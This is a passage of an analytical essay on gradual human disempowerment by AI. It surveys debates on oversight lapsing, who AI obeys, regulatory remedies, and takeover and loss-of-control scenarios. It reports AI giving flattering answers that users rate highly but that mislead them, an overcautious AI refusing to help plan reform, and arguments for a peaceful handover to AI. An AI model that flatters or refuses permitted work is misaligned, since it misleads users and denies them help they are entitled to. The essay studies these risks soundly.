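| Veto | A supervisor can cancel a mistaken demand | The supervisor still can, but rarely looks |
| Withholding cooperation | Staff can refuse an improper order | There are hardly any staff to refuse |
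| Taking the work back | The office can drop a bad computer system and rely on its examiners | The office has to train new examiners first |

People would probably lose understanding first. The agents would truthfully explain any demand if asked, but the office saves money only if people rarely ask.

People would keep the formal right to veto an AI's advice long after they had stopped using it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI that can only give advice comes to make the decisions in effect as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose a supervisor checks every piece of advice at first, and becomes 1% less likely to check the next one each time a check finds nothing wrong. After 200 clean checks, the supervisor examines only 13% of the advice (0.99^200). A test before launch might correctly find that no single piece of advice could do much harm,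 but only because the supervisor was still checking at that point. GideonF adds that organisations that use their veto may lose out to those that never do.

Staff who are replaced by AI systems can no longer refuse orders, and this loss may matter most to people outside the office. In September 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the American tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. AI agents that obeyed the president would have started the investigations.

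The fewer experts remain, the longer it would take people to take the work back. Suppose the office once had 5,000 examiners, and each experienced examiner can train two recruits a year, so the number triples annually. If the office had kept 200 examiners, it would have 5,400 after three years. If it had kept 20, it would need about five years to rebuild. With none, it would have to find teachers elsewhere, perhaps among retired examiners.

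Parliament could go on setting tax rates indefinitely, and would have more control over them than before, because obedient AI agents would apply a new rate at once and in every case. But if it set a vaguer goal, such as being lenient with honest mistakes, it would depend on the agents' own reports to know how they interpreted it.

### Davidson's objection

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) argues that the power to set goals is largely enough if AI is well aligned. Davidson expects people to do almost none of the work and make almost none of the decisions. He thinks this could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and insisting that they keep the important decisions might be like leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. On this view, it matters whether decisions are good for people and what they would have wanted, not whether people made them.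 If AI agents catch more tax evaders than human examiners did and treat fewer taxpayers unfairly, parliament's tax laws have more effect than before.

Davidson therefore treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a way of looking at two other dangers. In the most convincing versions, either the AI is misaligned or a small group of people ends up with the power. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of these. The estimate comes from rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, so it deserves little weight.

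A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If developers solve alignment, each of these people can have a truthful assistant that warns them when they are about to lose their power, and each has a selfish reason to listen. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Like the argument that owners of capital would keep their income, this argument applies much better to the people at the top than to everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that people who controlled a fully aligned AI powerful enough to dominate humanity would have an unparalleled concentration of power. The Nixon case is a small example of what such people could do if they needed nobody's cooperation.

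### Whom would the AI obey?

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied under Davidson's post that organisations will train AI to serve the organisation, not the person nominally in charge of it. In Kulveit's view, that person often serves the institution more than they control it. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax office, HM Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. The king had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money. The office still works in the king's name, but the king now has little say in the taxes or how the money is spent.

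If AI serves the government as a whole, officials may come to approve whatever it proposes, leaving no person with real power. If it instead serves the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

Davidson asked in return why the people at the top wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

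Davidson's questions are hard to answer in the case of a tax office with one minister and a clear job. As long as whoever writes the agents' instructions can rewrite them, people can change any purpose the institution has. Kulveit's argument is stronger where many factions write the instructions. His co-author David Duvenaud imagined a government that gives its AI muddled directives because some officials want world peace and others want to put their own country first. The factions keep editing the text, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one part of the government while everyone else is permanently pushed aside. The AI could obey its instructions throughout and still produce a result that no citizen would have chosen.

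Good advice might not help either. Kulveit imagined an official asking a well-behaved AI whether people are losing control of the state. The AI confirms that they are and says that only a massive reform would stop it. But it declines to help plan the reform because its safeguards forbid helping to destabilise a government.

### Kings who kept their titles

Duvenaud and his co-authors often cite kings as people who kept formal power but lost real power. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud asked how monarchs who once owned everything became figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre. He fears that people could likewise become the useless heads of a machine economy they don't understand, and that politicians could come to merely relay what AI tells them.

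A reader of Davidson's post objected that kings didn't lose their power gradually or peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded in 1649, James II lost the English throne in 1688, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later monarchs gave way without a fight because they knew what might happen if they resisted. By this analogy, AI systems would violently take over some countries and the rest would surrender. That would be the usual AI takeover scenario rather than a gradual one.

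The objection is right about how power first changed hands, but it doesn't explain everything that happened afterwards. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament since Queen Anne in 1708. The right to refuse lapsed through disuse, though nobody abolished it, and a monarch who tried to use it today would cause a constitutional crisis. A minister's veto over tax agents could lapse in the same way, without any violence.

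A bigger difference is that Parliament wanted the power it took from the king, whereas an obedient AI would not seek to replace its owner. The history of monarchy therefore supports Kulveit's point about institutions, which can pursue their own purposes, more than it supports the idea that a faithful AI would push its owner aside.

The same reader suggested a subtler cause that might apply better to AI. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them were sincerely persuaded to share power. AI could have similar influence if it wrote most of what people read. But the French court put up with Voltaire partly because it couldn't find anyone as witty to defend aristocrats. The reader thought that with AI, each side could probably have a writer as witty as Voltaire for very little money.

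### Do bargains get easier when everyone has a good adviser?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already criticised the original paper when it appeared in early 2025, before reading it in detail. Greenblatt argued that if developers can align an AI with a single person at little extra cost, people don't need a grand agreement to keep control. As in Davidson's answer to Millidge, each person's AI could look after their interests about as well as any rival's AI could look after the rival's. Shareholders and board members who want to keep their power will vote to keep it. Keeping everyone alive would be cheap, since food for all of humanity costs around 1% of world output and would cost a smaller share of a larger economy. Another reader replied that a life as comfortable as today's would cost far more than food. Greenblatt did expect some people to use AI to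 seize power from others, and thought the paper's remedies would do little to stop them.

David Krueger, also an author of the paper, answered with a thought experiment about two groups. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B does the same but insists on staying in charge. Krueger predicted that group A would win but its members would no longer be in power. Greenblatt asked why the winner would take everything, and whether staying in charge would set group B back once or continually.

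If groups A and B start with equal power and B falls 10% behind once, B keeps 47% of their combined power for good. If B falls another 10% behind every year, it has 4% after 30 years. Establishing that an AI can be trusted would set a group back once, while having people approve the AI's decisions would slow the group down every day. Krueger expects the setbacks to recur, because thorough checks will remain burdensome and those who skip them will get ahead. He also thinks it would be suicidal for an organisation to wait hours for people to meet and decide once AI can simulate the whole meeting in seconds. Greenblatt replied that people could let AI make all the decisions and still ask it, now and then, whether they were about to lose their power.

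Duvenaud agreed that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address. He replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, such as the one facing banks that would all prefer to keep their loan officers. He wasn't certain of this, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

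Governments already compete for business by taxing companies less than their neighbours do, and if they all cut their rates, they all lose revenue. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15%, but in January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. If AI companies came to provide most tax revenue, governments would have far more to gain from undercutting one another, and each finance minister's loyal AI adviser might truthfully report that a lower rate would benefit the minister's own country.

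Advisers could help by finding compromises that the negotiators had missed, or by showing each side where the race would lead. They could also make some problems worse. Krueger pointed out that there is usually no obviously correct way to divide the gains from an agreement. Suppose two countries would gain $100 billion in total by ending a race, and each adviser finds a way to commit its country irrevocably to accepting no less than $60 billion. The deal fails, although both countries would have preferred $50 billion to nothing. Duvenaud worries that countries could race to make such commitments first, and that weaker countries could refuse a complicated agreement because they suspect that it would eventually make them lose their power.

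Davidson described a further obstacle while trying to argue the other side. Before one country's AI can confirm that another's will keep a promise, it has to inspect the other's code and training data. The second country won't allow this, because it can't be sure that the inspecting AI will keep what it learns secret, so each AI has to be verified before it can verify the other.

People would also have to take their AI's advice. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that an AI that only follows its user's preferences won't make an unwise user wise. If half of the decision-makers let their AI negotiate an end to a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

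Better advisers would probably help most when rivals fail to agree because they misunderstand each other or can't foresee the consequences, and much less when rivals understand each other but want incompatible things. Davidson's optimism also depends heavily on the number of parties staying small, because larger groups find it harder to keep an agreement. But Davidson's own best account of how everyone could lose power involves about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries.

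Krueger doubted that even a few leaders would always try. A ruler might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Davidson replied that this story seems to involve misaligned AI, because otherwise the ruler could hand over power to an AI that represented the ruler's interests. Krueger disagreed, saying that the AI does what the ruler asks, and the ruler cares more about the next hundred years than about what comes later.

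### Do people want advisers that tell them the truth?

Davidson's argument also depends on leaders having truthful AI. In the version of the opposing case where alignment is solved, Davidson imagines that developers could make such AI but don't sell it, because people prefer AI that flatters them and states prefer AI that justifies what they are already doing. As a result, nobody gets a warning. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it, which may make it truthful elsewhere too, and because the developers' own staff would want honest models.

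There is a little evidence about what people prefer. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic wrote it with Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who both co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

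To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The table's last column counts conversations with signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. It includes both moderate and severe cases.

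| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The true rates of harm may well be higher, because people who regret following the advice don't always tell the chatbot. Moderate or severe potential for harm was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The rate was below 1% in software development and, according to a chart by Anthropic, about 3% in law and government.

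Users gave these conversations more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still approved. A separate model that Anthropic trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. This supports one step of Davidson's opposing case, since a developer that simply follows its users' ratings may make its AI less truthful. Only some users chose to give ratings, so the ratings may not represent everyone. In the same feedback, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic can't tell whether people changed how they use AI or only the mix of people giving feedback changed.

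The study provides almost no evidence about institutions, because it covers a week of consumer chats with one company's AI, not the agents that companies and ministries use. More fundamentally, people can lose control of an institution without being misled, as they would if the tax office in our example dismissed every examiner and let every veto lapse. Somebody whom a chatbot has misled about a partner's feelings can still vote, strike and work as a tax examiner. The study itself describes the loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what it measured.

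### Would a peaceful loss of influence be bad?

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argued in January 2025 that humanity could lose most of its influence without anything going wrong. Like Millidge, Barnett compares people to the aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, but he finds the comparison reassuring. He says few people regret the aristocrats' loss of relative power, because other people gained and the aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off. He also argues that AI systems might have interests that matter morally, in which case a flourishing AI civilisation could be worth having even if people no longer led it. He compares this to letting children grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully.

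Barnett expects the law to protect people who can no longer protect themselves. Barnett argues that any individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, yet most don't live in fear of it, and makes a similar point about pensioners. But other people write and enforce the laws that protect pensioners, and most of those people expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have no such reason to keep the law as it is. One reader responded to Barnett by asking whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their forests.

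*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a less radical reason not to worry about every transfer of control. People might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. For example, most taxpayers want a correct bill and a fair appeal, and don't mind who reads their returns. The paper also describes three ways people could lose power, taken from the philosopher Adam Bales. AI could dominate people, leave them unable to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Barnett's peaceful future could involve only the last of these, so whether it would be bad depends on how much it matters in itself who plays that part.

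Duvenaud replies that people don't have to settle whether a civilisation of AIs would be wonderful or a waste before deciding to stay in charge. If they kept control, they could decide later whether to create one. Duvenaud fears that competition would otherwise select for beings that like growth for its own sake. Wiblin objects that if some things are good whatever people believe, machines might achieve them without any person's approval. Duvenaud's argument also assumes that people would choose well and that waiting would do little harm, which might be false if AI systems already had interests that people were ignoring.

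Even so, it is a good argument for first handing over to AI the work that people could take back. A government that regrets automating its tax office can train human examiners again in a few years. If it had also given AI systems property and votes, it might need their consent to reverse that decision.

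## Would people notice in time, and what could they do?

A government can rebuild its tax office only if somebody notices the need while people still have the means to do it. In most accounts of gradual disempowerment, people notice too late or not at all. Critics doubt this assumption, because workers and voters have often resisted new machines, and most Americans already think AI is developing too fast.

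### Do gradual scenarios leave out resistance?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. For example, people who lose their jobs lose political influence, and then can't get the state to protect the jobs that remain. Real societies also have feedback that counters such changes, because people who lose their jobs may strike, vote for new laws or smash the machines. Jedlička's examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

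The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry went on mechanising. Courts also punished the Swing rioters harshly, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, so protesters can evidently delay the use of a machine even when they are defeated.

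Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could each slow or redirect automation, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of human influence less likely. People might even act before the most advanced AI exists, because they fear it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", and thinks that predictions of runaway progress in AI could turn out wrong because people respond to them by stopping it.

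The paper doesn't predict when this might happen, and it cites work by the sociologist Mark Granovetter that helps explain why nobody can. For example, 100 people might each be willing to join a protest once enough others have. One needs no company, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up protesting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the protest stops at a single person. The two crowds have almost identical opinions, so pollsters couldn't tell them apart.

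### Would slow adoption give people time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect institutions to adopt AI slowly too. They also think firms have a commercial reason to keep control of AI, since badly supervised AI makes too many expensive mistakes. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of supervising it. In a follow-up later that year, they explained that "normal" didn't mean trivial or predictable.

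In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how the outside world may also slow AI development itself. Agents that drive cars or book travel have to fail in real conditions before developers can correct them, and customers may not want to put up with the failures. Andon Labs' agents run a shop and a café that lose money, which fits this view. Programming is an exception, because developers can test code easily and have handed much of the coding to AI within a few years.

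Expert forecasts are weaker evidence for slow adoption than they seem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires economic deployment. However, in both questions respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 69-year difference is therefore probably due more to the wording of the questions than to researchers expecting institutions to adopt AI slowly.

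Slow adoption also has a disadvantage for anyone hoping that people will notice, because it makes each step smaller.

### Steps that look harmless

People may never get a clear occasion to resist. A bank might let AI recommend loans, then approve small ones, then approve nearly all of them. Customers would get faster answers and perhaps lower rates at every step, so anyone who objected would have to choose a slower and perhaps more expensive loan.

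Each step can also strengthen the people who gain from the next one. Jedlička describes a possible "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their staff and the many other firms whose income depends on further expansion. It would have the money and political influence to defend that expansion. Some people may also become attached to the AI systems themselves. In one experiment Jedlička cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak.

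Meanwhile, the opposition may shrink. If a bank starts with 1,000 loan officers and dismisses 10% of those remaining each year, no single round may seem worth a strike, but after ten years only 349 officers are left to strike. Jedlička's feedback could therefore start out strong but become weak by the time most people want it.

### Has opposition changed any deployment?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In an AP-NORC poll that October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Yet American legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). That could change after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

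People can worry about the pace of AI without noticing that nobody at the bank reads loan applications any more. They have reversed automated decisions fastest when they could see the harm and knew whom to blame. In August 2020, after the pandemic had led to exams being cancelled, England's exam regulator used a formula to set the A-level grades that decide university places. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government dropped it four days after publishing the results. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, lasted four years. The students all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them, while each welfare claimant received a separate letter. Loan refusals by an AI would also reach people separately, which would make a pattern harder to see.

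Companies have also reversed automation that worked badly. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had attributed to a voice bot, after the staff union showed that workers were struggling to handle calls. Neither case suggests that a company would give up AI that did the job well.

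Workers have sometimes stopped or limited automation for other reasons. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, and their contract, which runs until 2030, keeps fully automated equipment out of the ports. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios can't require them to use AI. Both groups succeeded because their employers couldn't manage without them, which would no longer be true of dockworkers once a port was fully automated.

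Opposition has therefore changed particular deployments, but not the general direction. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, but notes that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

### Measuring human influence

People would notice sooner if someone measured how much influence they were losing to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without human supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make. National statistical offices could collect these figures, since they can already compel firms to answer surveys.

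A bank could truthfully report that people approve all its loans even if each officer clicks "yes" to an AI's recommendation every 72 seconds. Regulators could detect this by planting errors. Airports already do this with software that occasionally adds a fake weapon to an X-ray image of a bag and records whether the screener spots it. A bank regulator could slip 100 plainly bad loans into the officers' queue each year. If the officers caught 80 at first and 15 a few years later, they would have stopped supervising. This test would be less ambiguous than counting how often people overrule AI.

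Measurements are useful only if someone acts on them. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on which results should trigger a response. For example, governments would reassess their plans once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They warn that a laboratory may not want to be the only one publishing such figures, for fear of how competitors and regulators would react. If a country refuses to measure, everyone else's figures are still valid, but its rivals may assume the worst about how much it has automated.

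### Reserving decisions for people

A law can also require people to make certain decisions. The European Union's data-protection law, in force since 2018, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The law may therefore still apply when a bank has an officer sign whatever the score implies.

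National regulators and courts enforce this law, and they can apply it to foreign banks that lend to Europeans. Another country's refusal to pass a similar law therefore has little effect on loans, benefits or medical care in Europe, but it matters much more where organisations compete across borders. A European manufacturer that waits for its managers to decide could lose orders to a foreign one run by AI. An army that waits for its officers has the same problem, so military agreements need some way to check compliance.

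### A tax on AI use

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax, a surcharge on the sale of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. At a rate of 10%, the provider would pay the government ten cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue, and a provider couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres.

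Cloud computing companies would do most of the enforcement, because they run the models and could check a provider's reported token counts against their own logs. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues admit that only these inspections would work today, and companies would resist them to protect their trade secrets.

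The spread of open-weight models makes the tax harder to collect. A company that runs such a model on its own chips sells no tokens and needs no cloud provider, so it could avoid the tax entirely. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, and perhaps devices on the chips that report how their owners use them.

The tax would also do little to keep people in charge. It would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a bank that replaced its loan officers with AI agents would presumably pay nothing on the tokens they used. Revenue could also be disappointing, because the tax is a percentage of the price, and the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling five- to tenfold a year. A task that brought in ten cents of tax this year might bring in one or two cents next year.

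If one country declined to tax tokens, the others could still collect the tax from their own consumers. A country that actively opposed the tax could do more damage. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to drop their taxes on digital services, and it could do the same over a token tax. Irwin and colleagues want a group of willing countries to act together, and point out that the EU passed its data-protection and AI laws despite American opposition.

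### Registered companies run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that courts can't punish an AI agent they can't identify, and that an agent can copy itself, hire other agents and disappear. They propose the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run but identifiable people own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court.

Every act of an A-corp would need a digital certificate, which anyone could check against a public register in a fraction of a second. Browsers already check websites' identities in a similar way. The register could also list limits, such as allowing a particular agent to spend up to $10,000 until the end of the year. If the agent caused harm, a court could trace its owner and seize the A-corp's assets. Arbel and colleagues argue that even agents that didn't care about the law would then behave more carefully, because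 they need money and computing power to pursue their goals.

Registration would have to be compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check the AI's credentials beforehand, and people such as money launderers would choose not to check. Arbel and colleagues would therefore also require businesses to verify the agents they deal with, and hold them jointly liable if they didn't. Unregistered agents from a country that didn't take part would have trouble trading elsewhere, though they could still deal with each other and with people who preferred secrecy. Arbel and colleagues hope that large economies could start alone and that others would follow to keep access to their markets.

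To the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment by letting AI accumulate resources, Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to somebody in any case, that governments can tax A-corps, and that people will still be able to vote and could ban AI from critical sectors. They assume that votes will remain effective, which is a large part of what is in dispute. Their scheme also relies on competition to eliminate A-corps that manage their resources badly, so the survivors would be good at protecting what they hold, rather like the firms in Critch's production web. A-corps would make it much easier to identify who is responsible for an agent, but they could also make delegating to agents safer and more profitable.

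### Pacing frontier development

Dario Amodei wants to slow development of the most advanced AI before it reaches everyone else. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* called in September 2026 for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined American legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests, and give evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the legislation would also let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk or whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

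Amodei's plan would also limit the use of AI to build more AI. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a regulator extended the period, before using it to build the next one, but could still use it for safety work. The wait is meant to prevent AI from designing its successors without people. The plan would not affect how much a bank or ministry delegates to AI.

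Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the plan to itself. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and intends to try a 14-day waiting period, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. A company gives up little by going this far alone, but the difference between the two waits suggests how much competition limits voluntary restraint.

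Critics doubt that the rules would be strict enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, warns that a company could comply with a risk-assessment law on paper and learn nothing from it, and reports that evaluators haven't received the full access that companies promised. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The government may also lack the staff. The American agency that Amodei suggests could set the thresholds gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

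A 90-day wait would be about as long as the best open-weight model's current three-month lag. If China abstained, the wait still wouldn't use up the whole lead, because American developers could keep working with their older models and followers would have less to copy. Amodei also wants to slow China by blocking it from buying chips and using foreign data centres remotely, and by restricting distillation. These measures make agreement with China harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of several rival companies supported the September proposal, but that President Trump rejected it and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back.

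### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to agree directly on human control of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: AI should do what people want and let them step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check them, and the technology should serve the public.

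The announcement describes no inspections or penalties, and G20 declarations don't bind their members. The UK AI Security Institute will publish proposed technical standards, which governments could eventually check compliance with. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute is "highly uncertain" how fast AI will progress, but fears that it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If the United States doesn't join, the Compact would leave out the country with most of the leading developers.

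Even full compliance might not prevent a gradual loss of influence. An automated tax office could meet all four aims and still have no staff left to refuse an improper order. Its agents would do what parliament wanted, officials could step in, experts could inspect the developer, and taxpayers would get correct bills.

### Fewer developers or less delegation?

| Proposal | What it would change | Who would enforce it | If one country stays out |
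|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring influence | How soon people notice | Statistical offices and regulators | Others can still measure, but know less about their rival |
| Reserving decisions | Delegation in chosen areas | Regulators and courts | Works for services at home, much less for exporters and armies |
| Token tax | Who shares in the profits | Tax offices and cloud companies | Others can still tax, unless it retaliates |
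| A-corps | Who answers for an agent's acts | Registrars, courts and trading partners | Its agents can be shut out of other markets |
| Amodei's plan | The pace of AI and how far it builds its successors | An American regulator | Its developers may catch up |
| Manchester Compact | Developers' duties and control over AI systems | Nobody yet | Depends on the country, but very weak without the United States or China |

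Limits on the spread of models and Amodei's plan both apply to a handful of companies, so they are relatively easy to enforce. Both could delay when AI outperforms supervised staff. But even if only one developer remained, it could sell agents to every bank, and it would have great power over its customers. Rules about delegation to AI have to reach every organisation that uses it. They would still be useful once anyone could download a model, because a regulator can inspect a bank's loans without knowing who trained its AI.

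The delegation rules that a country can most easily adopt alone tend to be the ones that cost its firms least. Businesses do not pay the token tax, so it does not hurt exporters, but it also gives them no reason to keep their staff. A rule that made exporters retain human managers would change far more, but it would put them at a disadvantage unless their competitors' governments did the same. Planted-error tests are worth trying early because they would be useful even though they cost little and need no foreign agreement. They could show which approvals had become meaningless while the bank still employed people who knew how to judge a loan.
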